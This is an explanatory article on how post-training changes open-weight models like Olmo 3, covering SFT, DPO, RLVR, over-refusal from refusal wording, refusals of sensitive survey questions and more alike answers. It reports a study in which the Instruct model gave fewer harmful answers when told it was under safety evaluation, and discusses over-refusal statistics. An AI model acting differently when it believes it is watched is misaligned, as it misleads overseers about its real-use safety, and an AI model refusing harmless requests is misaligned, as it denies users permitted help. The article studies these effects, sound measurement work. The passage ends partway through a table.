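# What safety and instruction alignment adds to open-weight base models, and how to design pipelines for tuning them

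## What separates a base model from an instruct model?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify as far as the licence allows. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. Developers often release such a model as a pair. The base model is a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) trained to predict text. The instruct model is the base model after further training, called post-training, that teaches it to answer users' requests and decline harmful ones. Anyone tuning an open-weight model for a field such as law or medicine must start from one of the two, and the right choice depends on what post-training changed.

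Outsiders can rarely see how that change came about. Barolo (2026) notes in *From Tokens to Agents* that open weights do not mean open data, and that most developers disclose little about their training data. Olmo 3 is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published the data, code and checkpoints from every stage, so anyone can follow the model from raw text to finished assistant.

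### One request, two continuations

Given the prompt "Write a short email asking my landlord to repair the heating", an instruct model returns the email. A base model might do so too, but it might equally continue with "Use between 80 and 100 words. Then write the landlord's reply", because English-language worksheets often follow such a sentence with more instructions. Both continuations are good predictions, and nothing in the base model's training marked the sentence as a request to answer.

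The training objective makes this plain. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of $T$ tokens, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. A position adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which does not measure helpfulness. A user can still get an email out of a base model by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is an email, such as a subject line followed by "Dear Mr Harris".

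### The training stages

Pretraining applies this loss to an enormous body of text, which for Olmo 3 was 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code. Midtraining uses the same loss on a smaller, selected and partly synthetic dataset. Olmo 3's has 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and about 6% of it is already instruction data. A short final phase on long documents increases how much text the model can handle at once and completes the base model.

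Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate desired responses to example prompts. For Olmo 3, other language models wrote many of these responses. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but normally sums it over only the response tokens, with the prompt as context. The SFT run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model covered 3.4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

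Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes next. Each training example now has two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Older methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it; as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Its loss is

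$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

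*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the ratios. If a reward $r(x,y)$ scores responses and a penalty discourages drifting from the reference model, the best model is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and only the ratios remain.

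DPO optimises the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, so the loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18. At the first step the trained model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$. The slope of the loss is −0.05 with respect to the chosen log-probability and +0.05 with respect to the rejected one, so gradient descent pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. If later updates move the log-probabilities to −19 and −21, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times(1-(-3))=0.4$ and the loss falls to 0.51. Log-probabilities of −21 and −23 would give the same loss, although the chosen response would be less likely than it was at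 the start.

Ettinger and colleagues use a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response in tokens. Their pairs also have little to do with human preference. In many of them, the chosen response comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, because the researchers reason that a model learns more from a wide gap in quality than from two good responses. Pairing responses this way does not by itself guarantee that the chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal.

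The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The program compares mathematics answers with known solutions, runs tests on code, and checks whether responses to instruction-following prompts meet the stated constraints. The Olmo 3 mix also contains general chat, which is only loosely "verifiable" because another language model grades the responses between 0 and 1.

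This procedure produced twelve public checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter size. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) later audited the safety of all twelve. The Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Starts from | Post-training data |
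|---|---|---|
| Base | random weights | none |
| Think SFT | Base | 2.27 million examples with reasoning traces |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | up to 200,000 preference pairs |
| Think (final) | Think DPO | about 105,000 RLVR prompts |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 2.15 million examples without traces |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | up to 260,000 preference pairs |
| Instruct (final) | Instruct DPO | about 172,000 RLVR prompts |
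| RL-Zero: Math, Code, Instruction Following, General, Mix | Base | RLVR prompts from the named domain, or from all of them |

Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT rather than Base because Ettinger and colleagues found that starting there improved the Instruct model. The step from Base to Instruct SFT therefore includes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

### Two kinds of alignment

Post-training serves two purposes, often grouped together as "alignment". Instruction alignment makes a model do what a request asks, in the requested form. Safety alignment makes it decline or redirect harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. Instruction alignment alone does not make a model safe, since a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow an instruction to write a phishing email. The two can conflict on the same prompt, with one favoring compliance and the other refusal.

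Olmo 3 uses separate data for safety and instruction alignment. Three safety sets (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) supply about 5% of the prompts for Instruct SFT and about 10% of those for Instruct DPO. The RLVR mix lists precise instruction following, mathematics, code and general chat, but no safety set. The final stage therefore trains instruction alignment directly but not safety, and measurement is needed to tell whether the safety behavior learned in earlier stages persists.

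### Chat templates, adapters and weight differences

An instruct model is still a next-token predictor. Software uses a fixed chat template to turn a conversation into text the model can continue. The template adds markers at the start and end of the user's turn and at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. These markers are usually special tokens with no other use. Ettinger and colleagues left them out of midtraining and separated messages with blank lines instead, because in trials, models that had seen the markers during midtraining began to emit them in their output.

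Prompt format complicates every comparison between a base model and its instruct version. Latif and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 base model its prompts as plain text to complete, but put the later checkpoints' prompts inside chat templates. This is a sensible way to run each model, but it means the difference in behaviour reflects the prompt format as well as the weights.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a way to tune a model with fewer resources than full tuning. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product, usually scaled, is added to it: $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Many tuning experiments use LoRA, including those in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless tuning data can weaken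 safety.

The weight difference is what remains after subtracting the base model's weights from the instruct model's, entry by entry:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The difference $\Delta=\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$ contains every change that post-training made to the weights. Scaling it by $\lambda$ gives $\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\Delta$, which is the base model at $\lambda=0$, the instruct model at $\lambda=1$ and a blend of the two in between. The difference can also be added to another model of the same shape, though this makes sense mainly when that model descends from the same base. If a developer publishes the intermediate checkpoints, the difference can be split into one part per training stage. For Olmo 3 Instruct there are four parts, and the first comes from Think SFT.

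### Counting refusals

To measure safety alignment, researchers send a model a set of harmful prompts and classify what comes back. Latif and colleagues used 1,200 public prompts from AILuminate and the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories of harm. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that give real harmful help:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $h$ equals 1 if response $y_i$ gives substantive help with the harmful request $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. When the prompts are adversarial, meaning that someone has worded them to get past the model's refusals, the same quantity goes by the name of attack success rate.

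A model that declines every request would have an unsafe rate of zero, so the unsafe rate needs to be reported alongside the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The most useful test prompts are harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?" XSTest, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, uses such prompts to test for over-refusal.

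The simplest way to classify thousands of responses is keyword matching. *Safety Offset Learning* counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and counts anything else towards attack success. This method is fast and repeatable, but it easily misclassifies responses. A response that opens with an apology and then gives full instructions counts as a refusal, while one that declines in unlisted words counts as a successful attack. The study therefore also reports a harmfulness score from a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the response and grades them.

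Judges apply different thresholds, so unsafe rates from different judges are not comparable. Latif and colleagues cut long texts to their first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters before judging, which can hide harmful material in the middle. For reasoning models, they judge the trace and the final answer separately, because the trace can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal.

Both methods are weakest on base models. Asked for something harmful, a base model may produce more questions of the same kind, a fragment of a news story, or the same line over and over. None of this helps anyone do harm, so $h$ equals 0, as it does for a refusal. Keyword matching instead counts this rambling as a successful attack because it contains no apology. Suppose a hypothetical base model gives real help on 30 of 100 harmful prompts, declines 10 using the listed refusal phrases, and rambles on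 60. Its unsafe rate is 30% under a judge, which groups the 60 rambling responses with the refusals, but its attack success rate is 90% under keyword matching, which groups them with the harmful answers.

A moderate unsafe rate in a base model is poor evidence of caution, because the model's inability to stay on the question may do much to keep the rate down. Instruction alignment removes that inability, and on its own it could make the model more dangerous by turning rambling into answers. A fair comparison between a base model and its instruct model has to count refusals, harmful answers and non-answers separately. Latif and colleagues report how often a model produced a final answer at all and warn that a missing answer is not a refusal, but they still count a rambling answer as an answer.

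## How does each training stage change refusals and harmful answers?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes most of the harmful answers, and later stages can bring some of them back. Latif and colleagues audited the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints and measured unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% for the Instruct model after SFT and 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. On AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%.

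### The Olmo 3 checkpoints in training order

Every checkpoint answered each prompt once, always choosing its most probable next token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answer safe or unsafe. A loading error dropped four of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. The last column below comes from SORRY-Bench's own judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that classifies whether a response fulfils the request. It labels far more responses harmful than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, so its figures are useful only for comparing checkpoints.

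| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe (%) | AILuminate, unsafe (%) | SORRY-Bench, own judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think (final) | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct (final) | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| RL-Zero Math | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
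| RL-Zero Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero Instruction Following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL-Zero General | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero Mix | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

Instruct SFT continues from Think SFT, although Latif and colleagues treat Instruct and Think as two branches from one base model. The Instruct model's SORRY-Bench score therefore starts at 39.0 for the base model, falls to 8.9 after Think SFT and 3.0 after Instruct SFT, and is 5.3 and then 3.9 after the two later stages. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces accounts for most of the fall. Further fine-tuning on direct answers removes about two thirds of the remaining harmful answers, though some of that drop may come from answering without a reasoning trace.

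I would take the rise after DPO as real for this recipe, but would not put much weight on its exact size. On SORRY-Bench, the rise from 3.0% to 5.3% is a difference of 10 prompts, from 13 to 23. When Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct SFT checkpoint at the same settings, it scored 3.9%, or 17 prompts, the same as the finished model. Under the main judge, the differences among the three Instruct checkpoints on that benchmark are therefore close to noise. AILuminate has more prompts and shows a clearer rise, from 4.8% and 5.4% in two runs before DPO to 8.9% after it. SORRY-Bench's own judge also shows a large jump, and the Think model's rate rises after DPO in all three columns.

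Reinforcement learning barely changed the Instruct model's unsafe rate, which fell slightly on SORRY-Bench and rose slightly on AILuminate. This is roughly what we would expect from a stage with no safety dataset. The Think model's unsafe rate fell on both benchmarks, which is harder to explain. Sampling settings matter less than the training stage. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. For Instruct SFT, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0 and reached 8.3% at 1.3.

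### Following instructions without refusing

The RL-Zero models show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Training on general chat raised the unsafe rate from 39.0% to 55.7% on SORRY-Bench and from 35.4% to 59.3% on AILuminate. We would expect this increase if the base model's rambling had been holding its unsafe rate down.

Unsafe rates for RL-Zero Instruction Following fell instead, to 10.3% and 13.9%. Latif and colleagues report no refusal rates for these checkpoints, so the drop could reflect refusals, empty but well-formed text, or both. A response can meet the stated constraints, such as length or a required phrase, without being of any use to someone planning harm. The drop therefore doesn't establish that learning to follow precise instructions also teaches refusal. The change from plain-text prompts to a chat template may also contribute.

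Supervised fine-tuning shows the same separation between following instructions and refusing, so refusal needs its own examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that several popular models tuned only for helpfulness were highly unsafe. Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made LLaMA models substantially safer without a significant loss on standard capability and helpfulness benchmarks. With too much safety data, the models began to refuse safe prompts that merely resembled unsafe ones.

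### How the wording of refusals causes over-refusal

How safety responses are written matters as well as how many there are. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instruction examples and 256 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, varying only how the safety responses were written. A typical safety response has a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the responses with or without each part, changing the rest as little as possible.

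They then tested the tuned models on harmful requests and on harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered, first for the harmless sets, XSTest and OKTest, and then for the harmful sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Safety responses used in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Mistral 7B: harmless | Mistral 7B: harmful |
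|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 / 41 | 2 / 2 | 49 / 55 | 1 / 0 |
| Statement only | 48 / 44 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 53 | 5 / 1 |
| Rationale only | 71 / 60 | 2 / 6 | 75 / 77 | 4 / 6 |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80 / 72 | 4 / 5 | 83 / 85 | 6 / 8 |

Removing the refusal statement let the models answer many more harmless requests, but compliance on MaliciousInstruct also rose slightly, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On four other safety benchmarks, which include jailbreak prompts, average compliance was almost the same with and without the statement (20% and 21% for Llama, 15% and 16% for Mistral).

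The next-token loss may explain this. If nearly every safety response starts with "I'm sorry, but", the model can predict that opening from an alarming word in the prompt alone, and a refusal is then the likely continuation. A rationale that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is harder to predict without identifying the request.

Several variations fit this account. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different refusal statements brought it to 55%. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the share fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. A fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal by itself.

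Another test attached the refusal statement only to training examples containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, compared with 88% when trained on rationales alone. But compliance on harmless prompts containing "money" fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word, so keyword associations cannot explain all of the over-refusal.

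Changing 256 safety responses shifted refusals substantially but barely changed general ability. Llama's average score on six capability benchmarks stayed between 53.3% and 54.1% whichever parts of the response Kim and Kim kept.

### Refusing sensitive survey questions

Harmful requests are not the only prompts that post-training teaches a model to decline. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign. For an answer $\hat{y}$ on a scale from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$, their accuracy score is

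$$A = 1-\frac{|\hat{y}-y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

where $y_{\text{human}}$ is the country's average answer. If the average on a four-point scale is 3 and the model answers 2, the score is $1-1/3=0.67$. The figures below are for Olmo 3 32B on the sensitive questions, with a prompt asking it to imagine being a citizen of the country.

| Olmo 3 32B checkpoint | Refusal rate | Accuracy of given answers |
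|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| SFT | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| Final, after RLVR | 0.357 | 0.667 |

From SFT onwards, refusals nearly quadruple while accuracy rises and then holds. The paper's caption describes refusals rising from the base model onwards, but the rate first falls, from 0.205 in the base model to 0.093 after SFT. This is probably because Zahraei and colleagues count any text that fails to give a value on the scale as a refusal. They note that several base and SFT checkpoints often fail to answer sensitive questions but show no gap between sensitive and benign ones. A base model that loses track of the question would produce this pattern. The base model's rate is therefore poor evidence of caution, and the fall after SFT probably reflects better question answering.

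The measure also counts some answers from aligned models as refusals. Human annotators checked 500 responses that the automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found an answer in 136 (27%). Some responses included a disclaimer about having no survey data, followed by an estimate. After Zahraei and colleagues corrected for this with a rule-based screen, the average gap in refusals between sensitive and benign questions across all 26 models shrank from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. The gap grew slightly for the DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 32B, so mislabelling does not explain their extra refusals.

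Steady accuracy could also be a selection effect, because a model that refuses more answers a different set of questions. Zahraei and colleagues checked this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo by keeping only the items that all four checkpoints answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

### Is the knowledge withheld or erased?

When a model refuses to pick a number, it still assigns a probability to each number as its first token. Zahraei and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and compared the resulting average with the survey. On sensitive questions, this hidden answer scored 0.718 where the models refused, while the answers they gave freely scored 0.690. Within the same 29 questions, the hidden answers scored 0.025 higher (p = 0.025). The models seem to retain the knowledge but leave it out of the response when they refuse.

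This small gap warrants caution for two reasons. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed the hidden score by an average of 0.147 per question, though not consistently in one direction. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the average advantage disappeared, and only a comparison of the full distributions of answers still favoured the refused ones.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that models can still produce answers they refuse to give. Asking how an average citizen would respond, instead of asking the model to imagine being one, cut refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6% and improved accuracy. Changing the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model turned refusals into answers in 42 of 48 test pairs, which would be hard to do if the model could no longer produce an answer. But the researchers found that information about differences between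 countries appeared in reversed form in the later layers of several aligned models. They accept that some information may be erased as well as suppressed, and they did not run this test on a base model.

### Why refusals and harmful answers can rise together

DPO doubled Olmo 3 32B's refusals of sensitive survey questions, from 9.3% to 18.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, it also raised the rate of harmful answers on AILuminate from 4.8% to 8.9%. These results come from models of different sizes and prompts with little in common, but Zahraei and colleagues report that across the Olmo 3 family, the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and benign prompts widens from SFT to DPO to RLVR.

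These results are compatible because training can change which prompts a model refuses as well as how cautious it is overall. Suppose a model gives each prompt $x$ a refusal score $s(x)$ and refuses when $s(x)$ is above a threshold $t$. Raising $t$ reduces refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and lowering it increases both. Training can also change the scores. For example, let $t$ be 0.5, and suppose a blandly worded request for help with fraud scores 0.6 while a survey question about homosexuality scores 0.4. The model correctly refuses the first and answers the second. If further training swaps the two scores, the model helps with the fraud and refuses the survey question, with no change in the threshold.

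Preference data could easily cause such a swap. Olmo 3's pairs often favour a large model's response over a very small model's, which rewards fuller and more useful answers. That effect may carry over to harmful requests that contain no obvious warning signs. The same pairs could also favour responses in which the large model says that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. Many of the disputed refusals in the survey study were like this, with the model dropping its assigned role and replying as an AI assistant. Declining to hold an opinion and declining to help with a crime are different behaviours, and training can strengthen one while weakening the other. Neither research team tested this explanation directly.

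Zahraei and colleagues suspect that DPO introduced the suppression. In Tulu 3 8B, they found an internal feature that was active on 28.6% of sensitive items and no benign ones. It had a similar effect in the DPO and final checkpoints. But they did not include the SFT checkpoint in this comparison, and they found no equally selective feature in Olmo or Llama.

### One set of weights, two modes

A model's unsafe rate can also change without further training. Qwen3 models can use the same weights to answer with or without first writing a reasoning trace. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes on the combined AILuminate and SORRY-Bench prompts. The paired difference in the table uses only prompts for which both modes produced an answer.

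| Qwen3 size | Unsafe, thinking off (%) | Unsafe, thinking on (%) | Paired difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +6.2 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.2 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +3.2 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |

Thinking increased harmful answers at every size, although the 8B result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The increase is larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points, if harmful material in the trace also counts. This is partly because a model with thinking switched off has no trace that could contain harmful material.

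The final Olmo 3 Think model is 3.7 points less safe than the final Instruct model on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points less safe on AILuminate. These gaps are about as large as the effect of the Qwen3 switch, so writing a trace could explain much of the difference. But the two Olmo models' training data also differ, and no experiment has separated the causes.

### Telling the model it is being evaluated

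A sentence of context can also change refusals, and the direction of the change may depend on post-training. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave the Olmo 3 7B base and Instruct models 20 requests, each in two wordings. Each wording appeared with three different prefixes, which described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. They sampled each combination seven times, for 840 responses per model.

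| Model and context | Refusal (%) | Harmful answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, safety evaluation | 25.7 | 26.1 | 48.2 |
| Base, live user | 36.4 | 20.4 | 43.2 |
| Base, standalone | 25.7 | 19.6 | 54.6 |
| Instruct, safety evaluation | 59.3 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Instruct, live user | 55.0 | 7.1 | 37.9 |
| Instruct, standalone | 47.5 | 6.4 | 46.1 |

When told it was under evaluation rather than talking to a live user, the base model refused 10.7 points less often (p = 0.011). The Instruct model refused 4.3 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance at this sample size (p = 0.14), but its harmful answers fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.024). If the reversal is real, a safety benchmark whose prompts mention the evaluation could make this Instruct model look safer than it is in use.

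The experiment is too small and its labels too rough to be conclusive. One request accounts for 29 of the Instruct model's 48 harmful answers. Blank replies count as refusals, and about 51% of the Instruct model's outputs on the harm-leaning requests were blank. Some of the 20 requests are harmless, such as summarising *Pride and Prejudice*, but the judge had no category for good answers to them, so the "neither" column may contain ordinary answers. When Burnat and Davidson repeated the labelling with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, the Instruct model still gave the fewest harmful responses under evaluation, but its difference from the base model was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). The prefix also mentions safety, so the Instruct model may be reacting to that word and not to the prospect of a test.

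## What else does alignment training change?

Post-training makes a model much better at following precise instructions, solving problems and holding a conversation. It also makes the model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and it can lead the model to misreport the contents of documents that contradict what it learned in training. Some of these losses accompany the improvements, while others depend on how the model is trained.

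### Gains at each stage

Ettinger and colleagues scored the Olmo 3 Instruct models after each stage of post-training. IFEval and IFBench contain requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The researchers used IFEval during development and kept IFBench for testing. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares chat replies with those of a reference model. PopQA tests recall of facts.

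| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

IFEval scores are already high after SFT. DPO improves chat the most, and reinforcement learning produces most of the later IFEval gains. Reinforcement learning has a larger effect on the Think models, raising the 7B model's IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2 and the 32B model's IFBench score from 34.4 to 47.6. Training the 32B model for about three times as many reinforcement learning steps raised its IFBench score to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

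DPO can improve a model with responses that are no longer good enough to imitate, because it contrasts them with weaker ones. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development version of the 7B Think model on the chosen responses alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO, which paired each of the same responses with a weak one, the average rose to 72.9.

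Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rise at DPO and then fall by 1.0 to 6.6 points during reinforcement learning in all four Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models. Repeated runs of this benchmark typically differ by about 0.2 points, so the falls are probably real. But these scores cannot distinguish forgetting from a change in how a model answers, so a fact that it produced after SFT or DPO and later missed may still be in its weights.

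The Olmo 3 scores start at SFT, so they don't show what changed from the base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured that change for the 7B models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. On WildBench, which grades replies to difficult user requests, the score rose from −2.0 for the base model to 6.1 for Instruct.

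### Where the base model does better

A model that is better at conversation isn't necessarily better at short, structured tasks. *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight base models with their instruct versions on 21 language tasks, such as classifying a text or extracting an answer from it. It used few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the one it has to solve.

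The instruct model scored lower than its base model in nine of the 18 pairs. The largest loss was 3.9 points, for Llama 2 70B, and the largest gain was 2.2 points, for Llama 3.2 1B. All four Llama 2 and Llama 3 instruct models scored lower than their base models, while all five from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 scored higher. Post-training therefore does not inevitably lower scores, although the newer base models also differ from the older ones.

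İrsoy and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages long, conversational replies, which are a problem when the task needs one exact word. Post-training may also damage knowledge from pretraining. Some of their tasks compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so wordy replies cannot lower the scores on those tasks.

A third possibility is that instruct models are less likely to continue a pattern. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave models the first 500 words of a text to continue. The base models continued it, but the instruct models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it until a system prompt told them to continue. Few-shot prompts also rely on continuing a pattern, though the paper did not test them.

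### Turning post-training down

İrsoy and colleagues then blended each pair of models without further training, using a method called partial adaptation. They multiplied the weight difference by a factor $\lambda$, from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the instruct model), and added the result to the base model's weights. At $\lambda=0.5$, a weight of 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the instruct model becomes 0.24.

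On the few-shot tasks, the Llama 3 8B base model scored 59.4 and the instruct model scored 58.3. A halfway blend, made by averaging their weights, scored 61.9, higher than either model and well above the 58.9 average of their scores. The blend was much worse at chat than the instruct model, with an AlpacaEval win rate 15.8 points lower.

The best few-shot score came at a $\lambda$ below 1 for all 18 models. For 17 of them, a blend beat both of the models it combined, with the best $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base model scored highest. Most gains were modest, and some of the smaller ones may be luck, because İrsoy and colleagues picked the best of nine settings on the same benchmark they report.

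The loss in chat quality also varied widely. At $\lambda=0.625$, Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.4 points higher than its instruct version on few-shot tasks and lost only 0.9 points of AlpacaEval win rate. For several large models, chat quality levelled off well before $\lambda$ reached 1, so a lower $\lambda$ could improve few-shot performance with little loss in chat quality. But reducing $\lambda$ also scales down whatever part of the weight difference produces refusals, and neither benchmark measures the effect on refusals.

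### Answers become more alike

Post-trained models give less varied answers to the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They removed the Think models' reasoning traces and compared only the final answers.

Their main measure turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, diversity is

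$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. If three answers have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.2. The table expresses the average over all 15 tasks as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Diversity, % of base |
|---|---|
| Base | 100 |
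| Think SFT | 38 |
| Think DPO | 34 |
| Think (final) | 38 |
| Instruct SFT | 62 |
| Instruct DPO | 39 |
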